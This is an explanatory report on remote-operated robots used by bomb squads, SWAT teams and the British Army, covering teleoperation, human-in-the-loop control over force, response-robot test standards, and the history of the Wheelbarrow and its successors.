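# Remote-operated robots in bomb disposal and SWAT operations: force, human control and added autonomy

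## What these robots are and what it means for a person to be in the loop

A person controls a remote-operated robot's movements from a distance, seeing through its cameras. Bomb disposal teams, which the military calls explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) teams, use these robots to examine suspicious packages and make bombs safe. SWAT teams, the police units that handle armed standoffs, hostage-taking and high-risk searches, use them to open doors, look into rooms and approach barricaded suspects, who have shut themselves in and refuse to come out. Both kinds of team send robots where a bomb or a gunman could kill an officer. Police bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s, and their use spread in the early 2000s, according to the roboticist Robin Murphy in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025). Operators mostly use the robots to apply force to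 objects such as packages and doors, but in 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot.

People usually say that a human stays "in the loop" in these operations. That is broadly accurate for police work today, but vague, because an operation consists of many separate tasks, software already does some of them, and more than one person takes part.

### The machines

The standard bomb disposal robot is a heavy vehicle on tracks or wheels with a jointed arm. The arm can carry a disruptor, which breaks a bomb's firing system apart before it can function, or a breaching tool for getting through a door or wall. A common model is Remotec's Andros. Atherton, in *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?*, puts its price at roughly $200,000 and says that it has a camera and a two-way microphone and that the operator controls it through fibre-optic cable, wire or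 radio. The robot's weight is a drawback. Boston Dynamics, which sells a competing robot and so has an interest in telling the story, reports in *Spot Joins Montgomery County, PA Sheriff’s Bomb Squad* that the bomb squad in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, once had to carry its 500-pound Andros up a flight of stairs that was too steep for it. Lighter tracked robots such as the PackBot do much of the same work. The commander of the New Hampshire State Police bomb squad told Police Magazine that his two PackBots now do jobs that the squad once sent a person to do, "right down to the actual disarm".

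Throwable robots are much smaller. An officer tosses one through a window or doorway and drives it around the room to see who is there. The Throwbot, a widely sold example, cannot climb stairs, open doors or lift things, so some teams also keep a larger tracked robot.

Four-legged robots are the newest type. The best known is Spot, from Boston Dynamics, which weighs 75 pounds and starts at around $100,000, though the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two with add-ons. Spot can climb stairs and, with an optional arm, open doors. CJTTEC, a US justice-technology centre, reports in *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications* that four-legged robots can get up by themselves after a fall but still lose their footing on slick floors. The centre could identify only a handful of US police agencies that had bought one. Using the manufacturer's figures, Kelly later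 counted more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams using Spot in the United States and Canada.

Indoor drones fly over clutter that would stop a ground robot, but their batteries run out sooner. A Massachusetts trooper who operates Spot told Kelly that his force's drones last 20 to 30 minutes on a battery, compared with about an hour and a half for Spot. CJTTEC adds that drones may struggle to navigate or keep a connection inside homes and under overpasses, and that they cannot open doors. Teams often use different types of robot together. Police Magazine reported in 2024 that Massachusetts troopers sent two PackBots and a Spot to look for a man who had reportedly fired a rifle at officers.

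### From camera image to command

Direct control of a distant robot is called teleoperation, and it runs as a cycle. When an operator drives a robot to the end of a hallway, for example, the robot's camera captures an image, and a cable or radio link carries it to a screen. The operator judges what the image shows, such as a doorway on the left and something on the floor that could be a cable or a shadow, and then gives a command with a joystick, button or touchscreen. The link carries the command back, the motors turn, and the robot moves a short way. A new image arrives, the operator compares it with what they expected, and the cycle starts again.

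The control equipment varies. Spot's operator holds a tablet that resembles a video game controller, and other officers can watch the same video on larger screens nearby. The controllers that police in Greensboro, North Carolina, used in 2012 had around 30 buttons, according to Police Magazine's *Robots at the Ready* (2012). The department's spokeswoman said that an operator had to be "completely familiar" with the machine, including its limitations.

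Each step in the cycle can go wrong. A dark room yields a poor image. A radio signal fades behind concrete, while a cable limits how far the robot can travel. If the picture arrives late, the operator is steering by where the robot was a moment ago. The police department in St. Petersburg, Florida, evidently anticipated some of these problems when it bought its Spot, because the extras it considered necessary included a 360-degree camera, an infrared camera and a radio system to extend the robot's range. Even with good equipment, the operator knows only what the sensors pick up and what colleagues pass on, whereas an officer in the same hallway could turn toward a noise or smell gas.

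### Which tasks software can take over

FAA's *Automation* (2003) uses a definition from earlier research: automation is a device independently accomplishing a function that a human used to perform. The definition applies to individual functions, so a machine can automate one and leave the next entirely to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) built a widely used model on this point. They separated four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each class to a different degree.

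A finer division into six tasks is more useful for robots in bomb disposal and SWAT work. The table shows who does each task on a four-legged police robot, based on the accounts of CJTTEC and Kelly.

| Task | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Balance | Software, continuously |
| Driving | The operator steers; software places the feet and deals with some small obstacles, while a large one such as a car may need the operator |
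| Grasping | Some robots open doors with minimal input; picking up an object needs the operator |
| Recognising objects or people | The operator and other officers, from the video |
| Choosing the next action | The operator, within what the commander has authorised |
| Applying force | The operator, where there is any force to apply; Boston Dynamics forbids its customers to arm Spot |

The table would be different for a tracked robot, which hardly needs balancing. On an older model, the operator does nearly everything else by hand. Software can also do more of the listed tasks than it has in ordinary police use. In a Dutch police test, software drove Spot around a mock drug laboratory of 15 by 20 metres, mapped the room, recognised hazardous substances, and grasped them and moved them into a container, according to Lidar News' *Robotic Dog Spot Enhances Safety in Drug Raids* (2024). The room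 was staged and the account comes from the trade press, so it shows that software can combine these tasks but gives very little indication of how often it would fail in a real laboratory.

The division between human and software control can also fall in unexpected places. Ghost Robotics, a US company that sells mainly to military customers, once exhibited its four-legged Vision 60 with a weapon mounted on it. The robot walked automatically, but the chief executive said that the weapon had no artificial intelligence and that a human had to trigger it. A different robot could be driven by hand while software draws a box around an object on the operator's screen and labels it "gun". Software would then be doing the task on which someone's life might depend, even though most people would call the robot manual.

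The operator and the software can also share a task. In shared autonomy, the control system combines the operator's commands with those of software that predicts or plans the task. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes the work left to the human as well as removing some of it. For example, an operator who no longer steers the robot has to monitor its steering instead.

### In, on and out of the loop

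A person is *in the loop* for a task when the machine takes each action only after a person commands or approves it. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody can stop it in time.

An older scale by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank describes the steps concretely. In the revised version on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, the computer at one level chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. At the next level it performs the action unless the human disapproves, and at the one after that it acts and then informs the human. A robot's gripper would wait for the operator's tap at the first of these levels, start to close while the operator could still press a stop button at the second, and close before the operator was told at the third.

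All of these arrangements can occur in the same robot within a minute. The person driving Spot is out of the loop for balance, since nobody approves each footfall. The same person is roughly on the loop while the robot steps around a small obstacle, and in the loop when it picks something up. Saying that a human is in the loop "for the robot" is therefore uninformative without naming the task. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and artificial intelligence, describes such phrases as "deeply ambiguous" unless the speaker defines which loop they mean. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, likewise accepts that on-the-loop supervision can apply to specific functions. It says that people can tolerate less autonomy as the task and surroundings grow more complex, especially where the task risks death, injury or damage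 to property.

A person's position can also change without any change to the hardware. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox on a system that can perform its functions with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a military drone from the company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission while its operator merely supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still made the final decision on whether to engage each target. The operator kept that role because of a written rule as much as the drone's engineering, and someone can rewrite a rule quickly.

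The terms don't indicate whether the person can decide well. Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, cites a 2015 Human Rights Watch report that counted humans as effectively out of the loop where their supervision was too limited. A supervisor with half a second to react would be an obvious case. Someone formally in the loop can have the same problem, such as an operator who must press "approve" before anything happens but has only a blurred picture to go on. The demand for *meaningful human control* is a response to this problem. Such control requires that the person have the knowledge, time and power to decide.

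The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon has no human-in-the-loop requirement, although officials and commentators often cite one. The directive's categories depend on who selects the target, and they match the loop terms only approximately.

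### Three cases of force

How much the operator's position matters depends on what the robot is about to do, and to what. Three cases recur in the evidence.

One kind of force is used against an object with nobody near it. For example, police might empty a car park before a robot fires a disruptor at an abandoned bag. If the operator has misjudged the bag, the loss is somebody's luggage, the robot, or evidence that investigators wanted. The most important check is whether the area is empty, and officers on the ground can help with it.

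Another case is force against an object with people behind or beside it. In Greensboro in January 2012, a man who had reportedly shot at an officer went back into his house and stayed there through tear gas. A police Andros robot breached the door. A smaller robot then climbed the porch steps, went in through the opening and located the man, who picked it up and slammed it on the floor until it stopped working. The robots used force only on the door, although an officer had earlier fired back at the man. The police knew he was in the house, but they breached the door before a robot had located him, and a breached door can injure anyone behind it. The worst example of this case is a bomb fastened to a hostage.

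The remaining case is force against a person, as in Dallas. The operator and commander need to know who the person is, what they are doing and whether the danger still exists when the force takes effect.

Some uses fall between these. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, police sent Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Kelly's account does not mention the robot hitting him, but the operator recalled that the man was "stunned" at the sight of it. It is debatable whether cornering a frightened, armed man with a machine counts as force, but police were clearly using the robot on a person.

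### The operator, the commander and the lethal-adjacent decision

The *operator* drives the robot, and the *commander* authorises what it does, such as opening the door, firing the disruptor or going upstairs. In a small team one officer might fill both roles, but they are distinct, and the Department of Defense directive also distinguishes the people who authorise or direct the use of a weapon from those who operate it. The operator may have noticed that the video froze for a second or that the lens was dirty, while the commander may know what the negotiator has just heard on the telephone. Large shared screens let both of them see the video, but the commander still lacks the operator's sense of how far to trust it.

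This gap is most dangerous in a *lethal-adjacent decision*, one that is not intended to kill but can foreseeably kill or lead others to use lethal force. Suppose an unarmed robot enters a dim bedroom. The operator sees a grainy image of a man holding something dark and reports over the radio that the man has a gun. Officers go in because of that report, and when the man turns towards them with the object, which is a phone, they shoot him. A human did every task in this example except perhaps keeping the robot upright, and the robot applied no force. The operator's report was the decisive act, and the officers may not have been told how unclear the image was.

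Such reports are a normal part of the work, and they can also prevent violence. In October 2022 a kidnapping suspect in St. Petersburg shut himself and a child in a vehicle under a highway overpass. A drone had connection trouble and police snipers could not see into the vehicle, so the SWAT team sent Spot. A detective told CJTTEC that the robot's video let the team confirm that the man had no firearm and tell the rescuers, who recovered the child safely. CJTTEC presents the episode as a success, and on these facts it was. But the rescuers relied on a single reading of a video feed, and if the team had missed a gun, they would have approached an armed man believing he was unarmed.

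If software rather than the operator had labelled the object in the bedroom, the officers at the door would have received much the same message, and each would still have decided for himself whether to fire. The Pentagon's directive would not cover that software even if soldiers used it, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are.

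## Manuals and test standards: how a remote operation is carried out

The technicians who drive the robot on a bomb call usually also decide what to do with the device, so the roles of operator and commander are less separate than in a standoff. US public-safety bomb technicians learn a common method at the FBI's Hazardous Devices School in Alabama and return every three years to recertify. The public cannot read their National Guidelines for Bomb Technicians, which were classified "law enforcement sensitive" when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported on them in 2013. Public evidence about the method therefore comes mostly from local manuals, training material and conference presentations.

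### Remote means first

Bomb technicians once worked mainly by hand. In Police Magazine's *Why I Joined the Bomb Squad*, Dale Goetz, who trained in 1979, recalled that a technician's kit then consisted of pliers, a knife, duct tape and, with luck, a flak jacket. The original bomb disposal robot, the Wheelbarrow, already existed by then, and the National Bomb Squad Commanders Advisory Board dates the first one to 1972. By the late 2000s the emphasis had moved to "remote entry", inspecting and opening a device while the technician stays as far from it as possible. Every accredited US squad had to own a robot by 2009.

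People often summarise the modern rule as using remote means first and sending a technician to work by hand only when someone's life is in immediate danger. The San Diego County Sheriff's Department's *Bomb/Arson Unit Operations Manual* (2019) comes close to this. Under the manual, technicians first decide whether the situation threatens life. If it does, they take whatever action will remove or reduce the threat, then return to the ordinary procedure. If only property is at risk, they use remote techniques, such as a robot or a hook and line.

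The manual is less strict about the approach, however. In its steps for an improvised explosive device (IED), or home-made bomb, the primary technician approaches and examines the item and "may" use a robot or drone to do so. The checklist in American Military University's *IED Countermeasures* calls for remote procedures "if possible", both when technicians inspect a device and when they render it safe (stop it from working as its maker intended). So a technician who walks up to a bag that threatens nobody hasn't necessarily broken a rule, since the robot may have failed or may not fit where the bag is.

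Humanitarian clearance teams, which remove explosives left behind by wars, have a stricter rule for what technicians do once they reach the device. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, published by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, sets out the international standard, under which technicians should neutralise a device by remote or semi-remote action rather than by hand. In semi-remote action, a technician typically places a tool beside the device and retreats before using it. The guide distinguishes a manual *approach*, which means only that the technician has left the control point and walked towards the device, from a manual *action*, in which the technician physically changes the device while close to it.

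That distinction clears up much of the vagueness in the police guidance. Carrying X-ray equipment up to a package is a manual approach, and cutting into the package is a manual action. There is more reason to stay away during the action because, as GICHD points out, any physical change to a device could set it off.

Whether a life is at risk also depends on what officers have already done. A suspicious bag in a full waiting room threatens life, but once officers have emptied the building it threatens only property, and the squad can work slowly with a robot. When evacuation is impossible, for example because a bomb is fastened to a hostage, the San Diego rule allows a technician to go forward but doesn't require it, and it counts the technician's own life among those at risk. The FBI school has added a crisis response course for attacks that may involve gunfire or wounded people as well as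 a bomb. Joe Davidson, an instructor, says technicians in those conditions have to work faster and their priorities change.

A technician who approaches in person also loses some perception. Davidson says a bomb suit weighs close to 100 pounds and reduces hearing, vision and flexibility. Comparing a robot's camera with an officer's unaided senses therefore exaggerates what a bomb squad loses by sending the robot, although the comparison is fairer for a house search.

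Written rules are weak evidence of what squads routinely do. Jay Henze, a former director of the FBI school, describes a "deviation spiral" in which technicians depart slightly from a safety standard, suffer no harm, and drift further until somebody dies. He wasn't talking about robots in particular, but technicians could easily get into the habit of skipping a slow robot approach to a bag that is almost certainly harmless.

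### A bomb call from cordon to final check

The work starts before the robot arrives. The Los Angeles Times' *Bomb Squad* described the sequence in 1995. The first officer on the scene evacuated the area, and a fire engine and an ambulance came. At least two technicians then set up a command post outside the cleared area and looked at the object through binoculars. The basic procedure has changed little since then. The San Diego County Sheriff's Department also requires two technicians, who tell the officer in charge that nobody should handle or move the item.

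Departments differ in who has the authority to decide. An archived rule of the City of Saint Paul put the highest-ranking bomb technician present in full charge of the scene, and only the chief, the assistant chief or a more senior technician could overrule that person. San Diego has a separate incident commander, but the technicians "advise" the commander of their intended course of action, which is less than asking for permission.

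Dow, in *You need to do what?*, argues for leaving the decision with the squad's commander while keeping administrators informed. Dow is a bomb technician in Tacoma, Washington, so he is arguing for his own side. He reasons that very few police executives have used these tools, and that an executive alarmed by a loud or destructive plan may look for an alternative that seems milder but is far more dangerous. This is persuasive for technical choices, such as which tool to use, but less so for decisions such as whether to evacuate a hospital, where moving patients has dangers of its own that a bomb technician has no special training to weigh.

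Heaven (2011) quoted the national guidelines' robot definitions in *Presentation to the 2011 Ground Robotics Capabilities Conference*. A general bomb response robot had to be capable of teleoperation, work for two hours without new power, and carry a gripper and disruption tools. Of the 614 robots that Heaven listed in US bomb squads, 451 were versions of the Andros, so the definition mostly described what squads already had.

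The guidelines allowed other kinds of control besides teleoperation. They took their general definition of an unmanned ground vehicle from a 2004 Pentagon plan, which allows for autonomous and semi-autonomous control and for "lethal or non-lethal mission modules". Nothing in Heaven's presentation suggests that bomb squads wanted armed robots, and the definitions were meant to let incident commanders know what equipment a squad would bring. Still, a robot that did much of its work on its own would have met the definition, as long as a person could also drive it by hand.

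Heaven reported that operators' requests in 2010 included a display of the arm's position, a way to judge depth on the monitor, and better pictures in all light conditions. Without these, an operator has to guess how far the gripper is from the object. In trials with the Michigan State Police, even well-maintained robots broke down frequently. These observations are more than fifteen years old and don't show how well today's machines perform, but they help explain why checklist writers add "if possible".

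A camera shows only the outside of a package, so technicians see inside with X-rays, which Henze calls "our bread and butter". Denser parts stand out in the image, and technicians have to infer from the shapes what the object is. In 1995, the Los Angeles squad developed its X-ray film at the scene. Robots can now send the image to the control unit, where technicians can enlarge it and, according to HowStuffWorks, share it with experts elsewhere. Nobody has used force at this stage, and many calls could reasonably end here if the image shows something harmless.

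If the object still looks dangerous, the technicians choose between moving it, disrupting it where it is, and detonating it. GICHD ranks the options roughly by safety, with remote methods above semi-remote and manual ones, and demolition in place above disruption or separating the parts. Police have reasons not to follow this ranking, because it would mean blowing up most devices where they lie, and an explosion damages the surroundings and scatters evidence. Goetz told Police Magazine that the military, which handled civilian calls before the 1970s, did blow up devices in place, and that this wasn't always the best option for local agencies.

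San Diego County ranks its priorities as public safety, the safety of deputies, evidence, property and, last, public convenience. Putting people's safety ahead of property explains some decisions that look extreme. Dow mentions a March 2025 call on which the Los Angeles police bomb squad deliberately burned a house in a residential neighbourhood so that nobody would have to carry out the dangerous explosives that somebody had made inside.

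Disruption depends on speed because the disruptor must drive water or a solid projectile into the bomb before its parts can work together to explode. The attempt can set the bomb off, so the squad has to prepare the area as if it will. The disruptor is also dangerous to anyone in front of it, even if the package turns out to be harmless. Squads can sometimes avoid using an explosive tool. Heaven described proposals for robots that would take objects apart with mechanical cutters and spreaders.

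The operator aims through the robot's camera, and a person gives the command to fire. If officers have cleared the area, this is force against an object with nobody near it. It becomes force against an object with people beside it if a neighbour has refused to leave the flat next door. The picture on the operator's screen is the same in both cases, so the officers on the cordon have to tell the operator about the neighbour.

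Moving a device instead of disrupting it avoids a blast at the scene but creates a risk of one along the route. San Diego's technicians load the device, remotely if possible, into a containment vessel, a strong chamber that can hold or vent an explosion. Marked patrol cars may escort the vehicle carrying it. The crew and escorts are then close to the device for the whole journey, even if using a robot kept them away from it earlier.

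A bang doesn't prove that the device is safe, so somebody has to check it afterwards. The robot's camera can show whether the parts have separated, and a technician may then approach to confirm that the device is safe and collect evidence. San Diego County's squad must never put a functional device into an explosives store. Only explosives that a technician has rendered safe may go in, so a mistake in the final check could put a live bomb next to a large quantity of other explosives.

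### A standoff from telephone to entry

SWAT teams often get their robots from the bomb squad. The San Diego bomb unit, for instance, offers robots and drones to tactical teams throughout the county, and its technicians sometimes join a SWAT team on high-risk searches where officers expect explosives.

John Wipfler, an emergency physician, describes one such operation in *Tactical Use of Robots in a Barricaded Suspect / High Risk Arrest* (2020), published by the American College of Emergency Physicians. After a shooting in a midwestern town, a suspect ran into a house police knew for drug dealing. They didn't know how many people were inside. Police obtained warrants, and negotiators called to the occupants over loudspeakers for several hours without success. The team then used a robot to deliver a telephone. One suspect stepped out to collect it, and after talking to the negotiators, the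 people inside came out one at a time. Police gave them directions through the robot and arrested three people without anyone being hurt.

The robot kept the two officers away from the door, but they still walked down the alley with it. It used no force at any stage. The negotiators did the persuading that led to the surrender, but the robot gave them a far better way to talk. Wipfler took the photographs at the scene and was evidently pleased with how things went, so his account is better evidence of how a phone delivery works than of how often it succeeds.

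If talking fails, a SWAT team can escalate. The table shows the usual practice at each step, although departments differ on which officer must give the order.

| Step | Who decides | What the operator can see | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a phone | The commander, with the negotiators | The route, the doorway and anyone who comes to it | None |
| Looking into rooms | The commander sends the robot; the operator chooses where to point the camera | Part of one room at a time | None from the robot, but the operator's report can lead to force |
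| Opening or breaching a door | The commander | The outside of the door | Against an object, with people possibly behind it |
| Breaking a window | The commander | The glass, and perhaps a curtain | Against an object, with people possibly behind it |
| Releasing gas | The commander | The opening and the cloud, but often not the people in it | Against people |
| Clearing the way for officers | The commander decides when they enter; each officer decides whether to fire | The places the robot has already searched | None, unless officers or the robot use it on someone |

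A robot may only need to turn the handle with its gripper to open a door. Mechanical breaching tools push, pull or cut whatever holds the door shut, while explosive breaching uses a charge. According to Police Magazine, bomb technicians may help SWAT teams with explosive entries. They usually empty the area before using an explosive tool, but in a standoff police breach the door because somebody inside won't come out.

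In Greensboro, as described earlier, police breached the door before a robot had located the man. That order is hard to avoid. Police often want the door or window open to get a camera in, so they have to use force before they know how risky it is. A throwable robot or a small drone may need only a window, but somebody still has to break the glass without knowing who is behind it. If another window already gives a view of the room, the team can at least look there first.

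Gas delivered by a robot should be classed as force against a person, even if nobody aimed the canister at anyone. It is meant to make a room unbearable by irritating people's eyes and airways, and it affects everyone inside, including any hostage or child whom police don't know about. It is easy to misclassify because, from the operator's chair, putting a canister into a room may seem much like breaking a window.

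When the team enters, police use the robot to check where nobody is waiting, which is harder than finding someone. A sighting establishes where a person was at that moment, but someone may be hiding in the wardrobe of a bedroom that looks empty, or may enter the room after the robot leaves. A delay in the picture adds to this uncertainty. In the operation that Wipfler describes, officers still searched the house slowly with cameras and mirrors after three people had surrendered, while a medical team waited close by.

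### What current robots do by themselves

Robot makers advertise software that takes over parts of this work, including foot placement on stairs for four-legged robots. Preset arm positions let an operator fold or raise the arm with one command instead of moving each joint. Some robots can retrace their route when they lose the radio signal. Mapping software, which Spot used in the Dutch police test, builds a plan of the building as the robot moves.

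None of these functions decides to use force, and all of them would help a tired operator, but they can still cause trouble in a bomb or SWAT operation. A preset that safely folds the arm in an empty car park may swing it into a package on a crowded shelf. A robot that has lost its signal is temporarily out of its operator's control, so nobody may be able to stop it if it starts to drive back. Driving back is useful in an empty corridor, but if the robot is holding a suspected bomb, or officers have moved into the corridor behind it, the operator might much prefer that it stay where it is. The squad needs to know before the operation begins whether the robot is set to drive back when it loses its signal.

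Manufacturers tend to make broad claims about these robots. Boston Dynamics says that Spot helps police gather intelligence, protect officers and manage high-risk standoffs. These claims concern the outcome of whole operations, and a squad considering a purchase would also want much narrower facts, such as how often the robot falls on a wet staircase.

### What the standard tests measure

NIST has worked with ASTM International, a standards organisation, on tests for "response robots". SDM's *Proposed ASTM Int'l Test Methods for Robots Will Support Bomb Squads* (2016) reported that ASTM was doubling an existing set of 15 tests for these robots, which range from small throwable models to 1,100-pound machines. Occupational Health & Safety's *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods* (2016) reported that the larger set would measure a robot's basic capabilities, the reliability of its assistive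 and autonomous behaviours, and its remote operator's skill.

The tests break an operation into small physical tasks. Some test movement, such as sustained speed or towing a load. Others, in NIST's *Dexterity, Strength, and C-IED/EOD Tests* (2021), test the handling work that bomb disposal requires. In a typical test, the operator controls the robot without seeing it directly and repeats the task in a standard apparatus. The testers count the successful repetitions and record the time. NIST developed the apparatus through robot competitions and exercises at responders' training sites.

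The repetitions are important because one good demonstration is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. If a robot fails at a task one time in five and each attempt is independent, it will still complete ten attempts in a row about 11 per cent of the time, but thirty in a row only about once in 800 tries. NIST therefore wants statistically significant data so that buyers can compare models. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi report that purchasers have used the standards to specify more than $60 million worth of robots for soldiers, bomb squads and hazardous-materials teams.

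Bomb squads have also set time limits for larger tasks. In the guidelines that Heaven quoted, a crew using a robot meant for vehicle bombs had to unload it, fit a tool and get it to the target within 20 minutes. This tests the crew and robot together, which is closer to a real call but makes it harder to tell whether the crew or the robot was slow.

The smaller tests can partly separate the robot's performance from the operator's. A difference in scores on a task mostly reflects the robots if the same operator drove both, and the operators if they drove the same robot. Jacoff and colleagues describe operators' skills as "very perishable", so a department could repeat the tests to find out whether someone who drove well last year still does. This would be inexpensive and arguably more useful than a certificate showing that the person once attended a course.

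A test of this kind can also show how reliably software performs a task, for example that a robot climbed a staircase in 29 of 30 attempts. That result would not show whether sending the robot up the stairs was a good idea, or whether the person at the top would react calmly. An operator could also earn an excellent score for steering and grasping and still mistake a phone for a gun. The published categories of mobility, dexterity and strength do not cover judging people, which is the operator's most consequential task in many standoffs.

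Testing that judgement would take a different sort of exercise. Role players could hold various objects in poor light while the operator reports to a commander who can't see the screen. The testers would record mistaken identifications and whether the operator admitted being unsure, because "he's holding something dark and the picture is bad" may be the best available answer. The exercise would have to include harmless people as well as armed ones, or operators would soon learn to report a gun every time. The FBI school already uses role players in some of its bomb rescue scenarios, so the practical obstacles don't seem large. Agreeing on how to score the exercise would be harder, since a false report of a gun and a missed gun can each get somebody killed.

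## Military records: from Northern Ireland to Ukraine and Gaza

Armies began sending robots to bombs about a decade before police squads did, so they have the longest record. That record is skewed toward successes, because armies and manufacturers announce those and often keep failures secret. They also rarely compare teams that had robots with similar teams that didn't. The British Army's first bomb disposal robot, the Wheelbarrow, comes closest to a before-and-after test, because there are counts of technicians' deaths for the months before and after it arrived.

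### The Wheelbarrow

At the start of the 1970s, British soldiers in Northern Ireland still took bombs apart by hand. Eight bomb disposal operators died trying to defuse bombs between January 1971 and August 1972, according to a letter that the MP Nick Hawkins read out in Parliament (Hansard, 1998). The letter's unnamed writer had served as a bomb disposal officer in Belfast in 1972 and later ran the Metropolitan Police's explosives office.

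In early 1972 the Army introduced the Pigstick, a disruptor that fires a jet of water. It worked well, but its muzzle had to be within three inches of the bomb, so somebody still had to walk up and place it. Bombers noticed this and began setting timers to run out at about the time an operator would arrive. The Army responded with long "soak times", during which everyone waited at a distance. This protected the operators, but nearly all hand-delivered bombs then exploded, and a hoax could close a street for hours. Bombers also turned to car bombs, against which the Pigstick was almost useless.

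The letter writer explained that dragging a car bomb just ten metres could mean broken windows instead of major structural damage. The difficulty was attaching the tow rope. Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller, who ran equipment trials at a military vehicle establishment in Chertsey, heard about the problem in passing from the Army's senior bomb disposal officer in Northern Ireland. Miller had already made a lawnmower cut his grass unattended by tethering it to a post so that the line wound in a little on each lap. Working largely in his own time, he adapted an electrically powered garden machine from a local firm. The Army first used the adapted machine in late August 1972.

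The earliest Wheelbarrows only attached tow ropes to car bombs. Miller then designed fittings that let the robot carry a disruptive weapon to a car, position it and back away, and later fitted the Pigstick itself. Intersec (2018) describes the same shift from towing car bombs to dealing with them where they stood, without a person approaching them. With a robot-mounted Pigstick, an operator could attack a hand-delivered bomb within minutes of arriving instead of waiting out a soak time. A soldier controlled the robot and the target was an object, but a failed attempt could set off a very large charge in a city street, endangering anyone still inside the cordon.

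Early Wheelbarrows delivered explosive charges as often as disabling tools, according to Standing Well Back's *Goliath*, a blog post on the history of these machines. The post links them to the Goliath, a small remote-controlled German tank of the Second World War that crawled up to Allied armour and exploded. Papers Past's *Purchase of robots ‘insurance premium’*, a New Zealand newspaper report from 1978, noted an "uncanny resemblance" between the two. A tracked vehicle that can carry a charge to a car bomb can carry one to a tank or a house with very little re-engineering.

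### What 400 lost robots show

More than 400 Wheelbarrows are widely said to have been lost in operation, each perhaps in place of a person. The figure appears in the letter that Hawkins read out, and it covers 1972 to 1978 and includes machines that Britain had exported. The writer said that nobody could give firm statistics, but that "in many of these cases, it can be assumed" that losing the machine had saved an operator's life. He was well qualified to judge, having twice been awarded the George Medal for bomb disposal. But he was writing in support of Miller's claim for an inventor's award, so he had a reason to put the case strongly.

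The 400 lost robots can't be counted as 400 lives saved. Without the Wheelbarrow, operators might have stayed back and let the bomb explode, as they did under the soak-time rule, and the loss would then have been a building. A squad can also send a robot towards a device that no sensible commander would let a person approach, and some robots may have been wrecked by the charges they were delivering. The count also leaves out any Wheelbarrow that disrupted a bomb and rolled back undamaged, though it may have saved its operator.

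Eight operators died in the 20 months before the robot arrived, a rate of 0.4 a month. At that rate, about 30 more would have died in Northern Ireland between September 1972 and the end of 1978. This estimate is rough, because the bombing changed over those years and exported machines worked elsewhere, but it makes a figure of several hundred lives saved in Northern Ireland hard to support.

The deaths that did occur are better evidence. According to the letter, three operators died in the 16 months from September 1972, which cuts the monthly rate by slightly more than half. With numbers this small, luck could account for a good deal of the improvement. If the underlying risk had not changed at all, the eleven deaths would still have split at least this favourably about one time in five. The longer trend is more convincing. *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive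 device disposal* (2015), a Cranfield University thesis, counts 17 of the Army's bomb disposal specialists and three other team members killed in Northern Ireland, most of them in the early 1970s. By 2007 the Army had dealt with more than 56,000 incidents there. (Other totals differ slightly. House of Commons' *Army Bomb Disposal Unit* (1993), a motion honouring the unit, also gives 20 deaths, while the MP Jim Shannon has put the number at 23.)

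The work clearly became safer, but the robot wasn't the only change. The Pigstick had arrived a few months earlier, and soak times were keeping operators away from bombs that were about to explode. The New Zealand colonel who recommended buying Wheelbarrows in 1978 compared the robot to "one club in a golf bag". The thesis argues that the most important changes were conceptual, as the Army turned lessons from its casualties into principles and rules. These explanations are hard to separate, since a rule about keeping your distance is far easier to follow when a machine can do the work.

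The evidence supports the view that the Wheelbarrow saved many lives, but it doesn't support a specific number. John Spellar, the defence minister who rejected Miller's claim in the 1998 debate, said in the same speech that the work had "without question" saved many lives. He was arguing against an award, so he had no reason to exaggerate.

### The T7 and the current trials

The Army replaced its Wheelbarrows with the T7, a large tracked robot from the American company L3Harris. Joint Forces News' *British Army Receives Pioneering Bomb Disposal Robots* identified the old robots as the Mk8B version. According to Shephard's *L3Harris delivers final bomb disposal robot* (2021), the Ministry of Defence ordered 56 T7s in 2017 for £55.3 million and took up a £36 million option for more in 2019. L3Harris (2021) put the final total at 122. That works out at roughly £750,000 a robot, although the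 contracts presumably covered more than the machines. L3Harris also said that the Army had deployed the T7s in the UK, Cyprus and Gibraltar.

The T7 remains a teleoperated robot. Its main advance for the operator is force feedback, or haptic control, which makes the hand controller push back when the gripper meets resistance. An operator who can't judge depth on a flat screen can still feel when the gripper touches the bag. The ministry has since bought 50 smaller L3Harris robots, the T4, for £32 million, also with haptic control. *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*, from the ministry's procurement organisation, DE&S, says Army and Royal Navy teams will use them to support the emergency services. Much of this work is routine and domestic. *British Army acquires robots for bomb disposal*, a UA.News article relaying a UK Defence Journal report, gives the Army's figure of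 more than 2,500 call-outs across the UK each year.

Added autonomy has so far appeared mainly in trials. In February 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a four-day trial run by its research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* (ASDNews, 2025), a reprint of the announcement, describes robots opening and closing doors autonomously, climbing stairs, inspecting home-made bombs and firing disruptors at them. The ministry specified autonomy for the doors, but it did not say how many attempts failed or, more importantly, who gave the command to fire.

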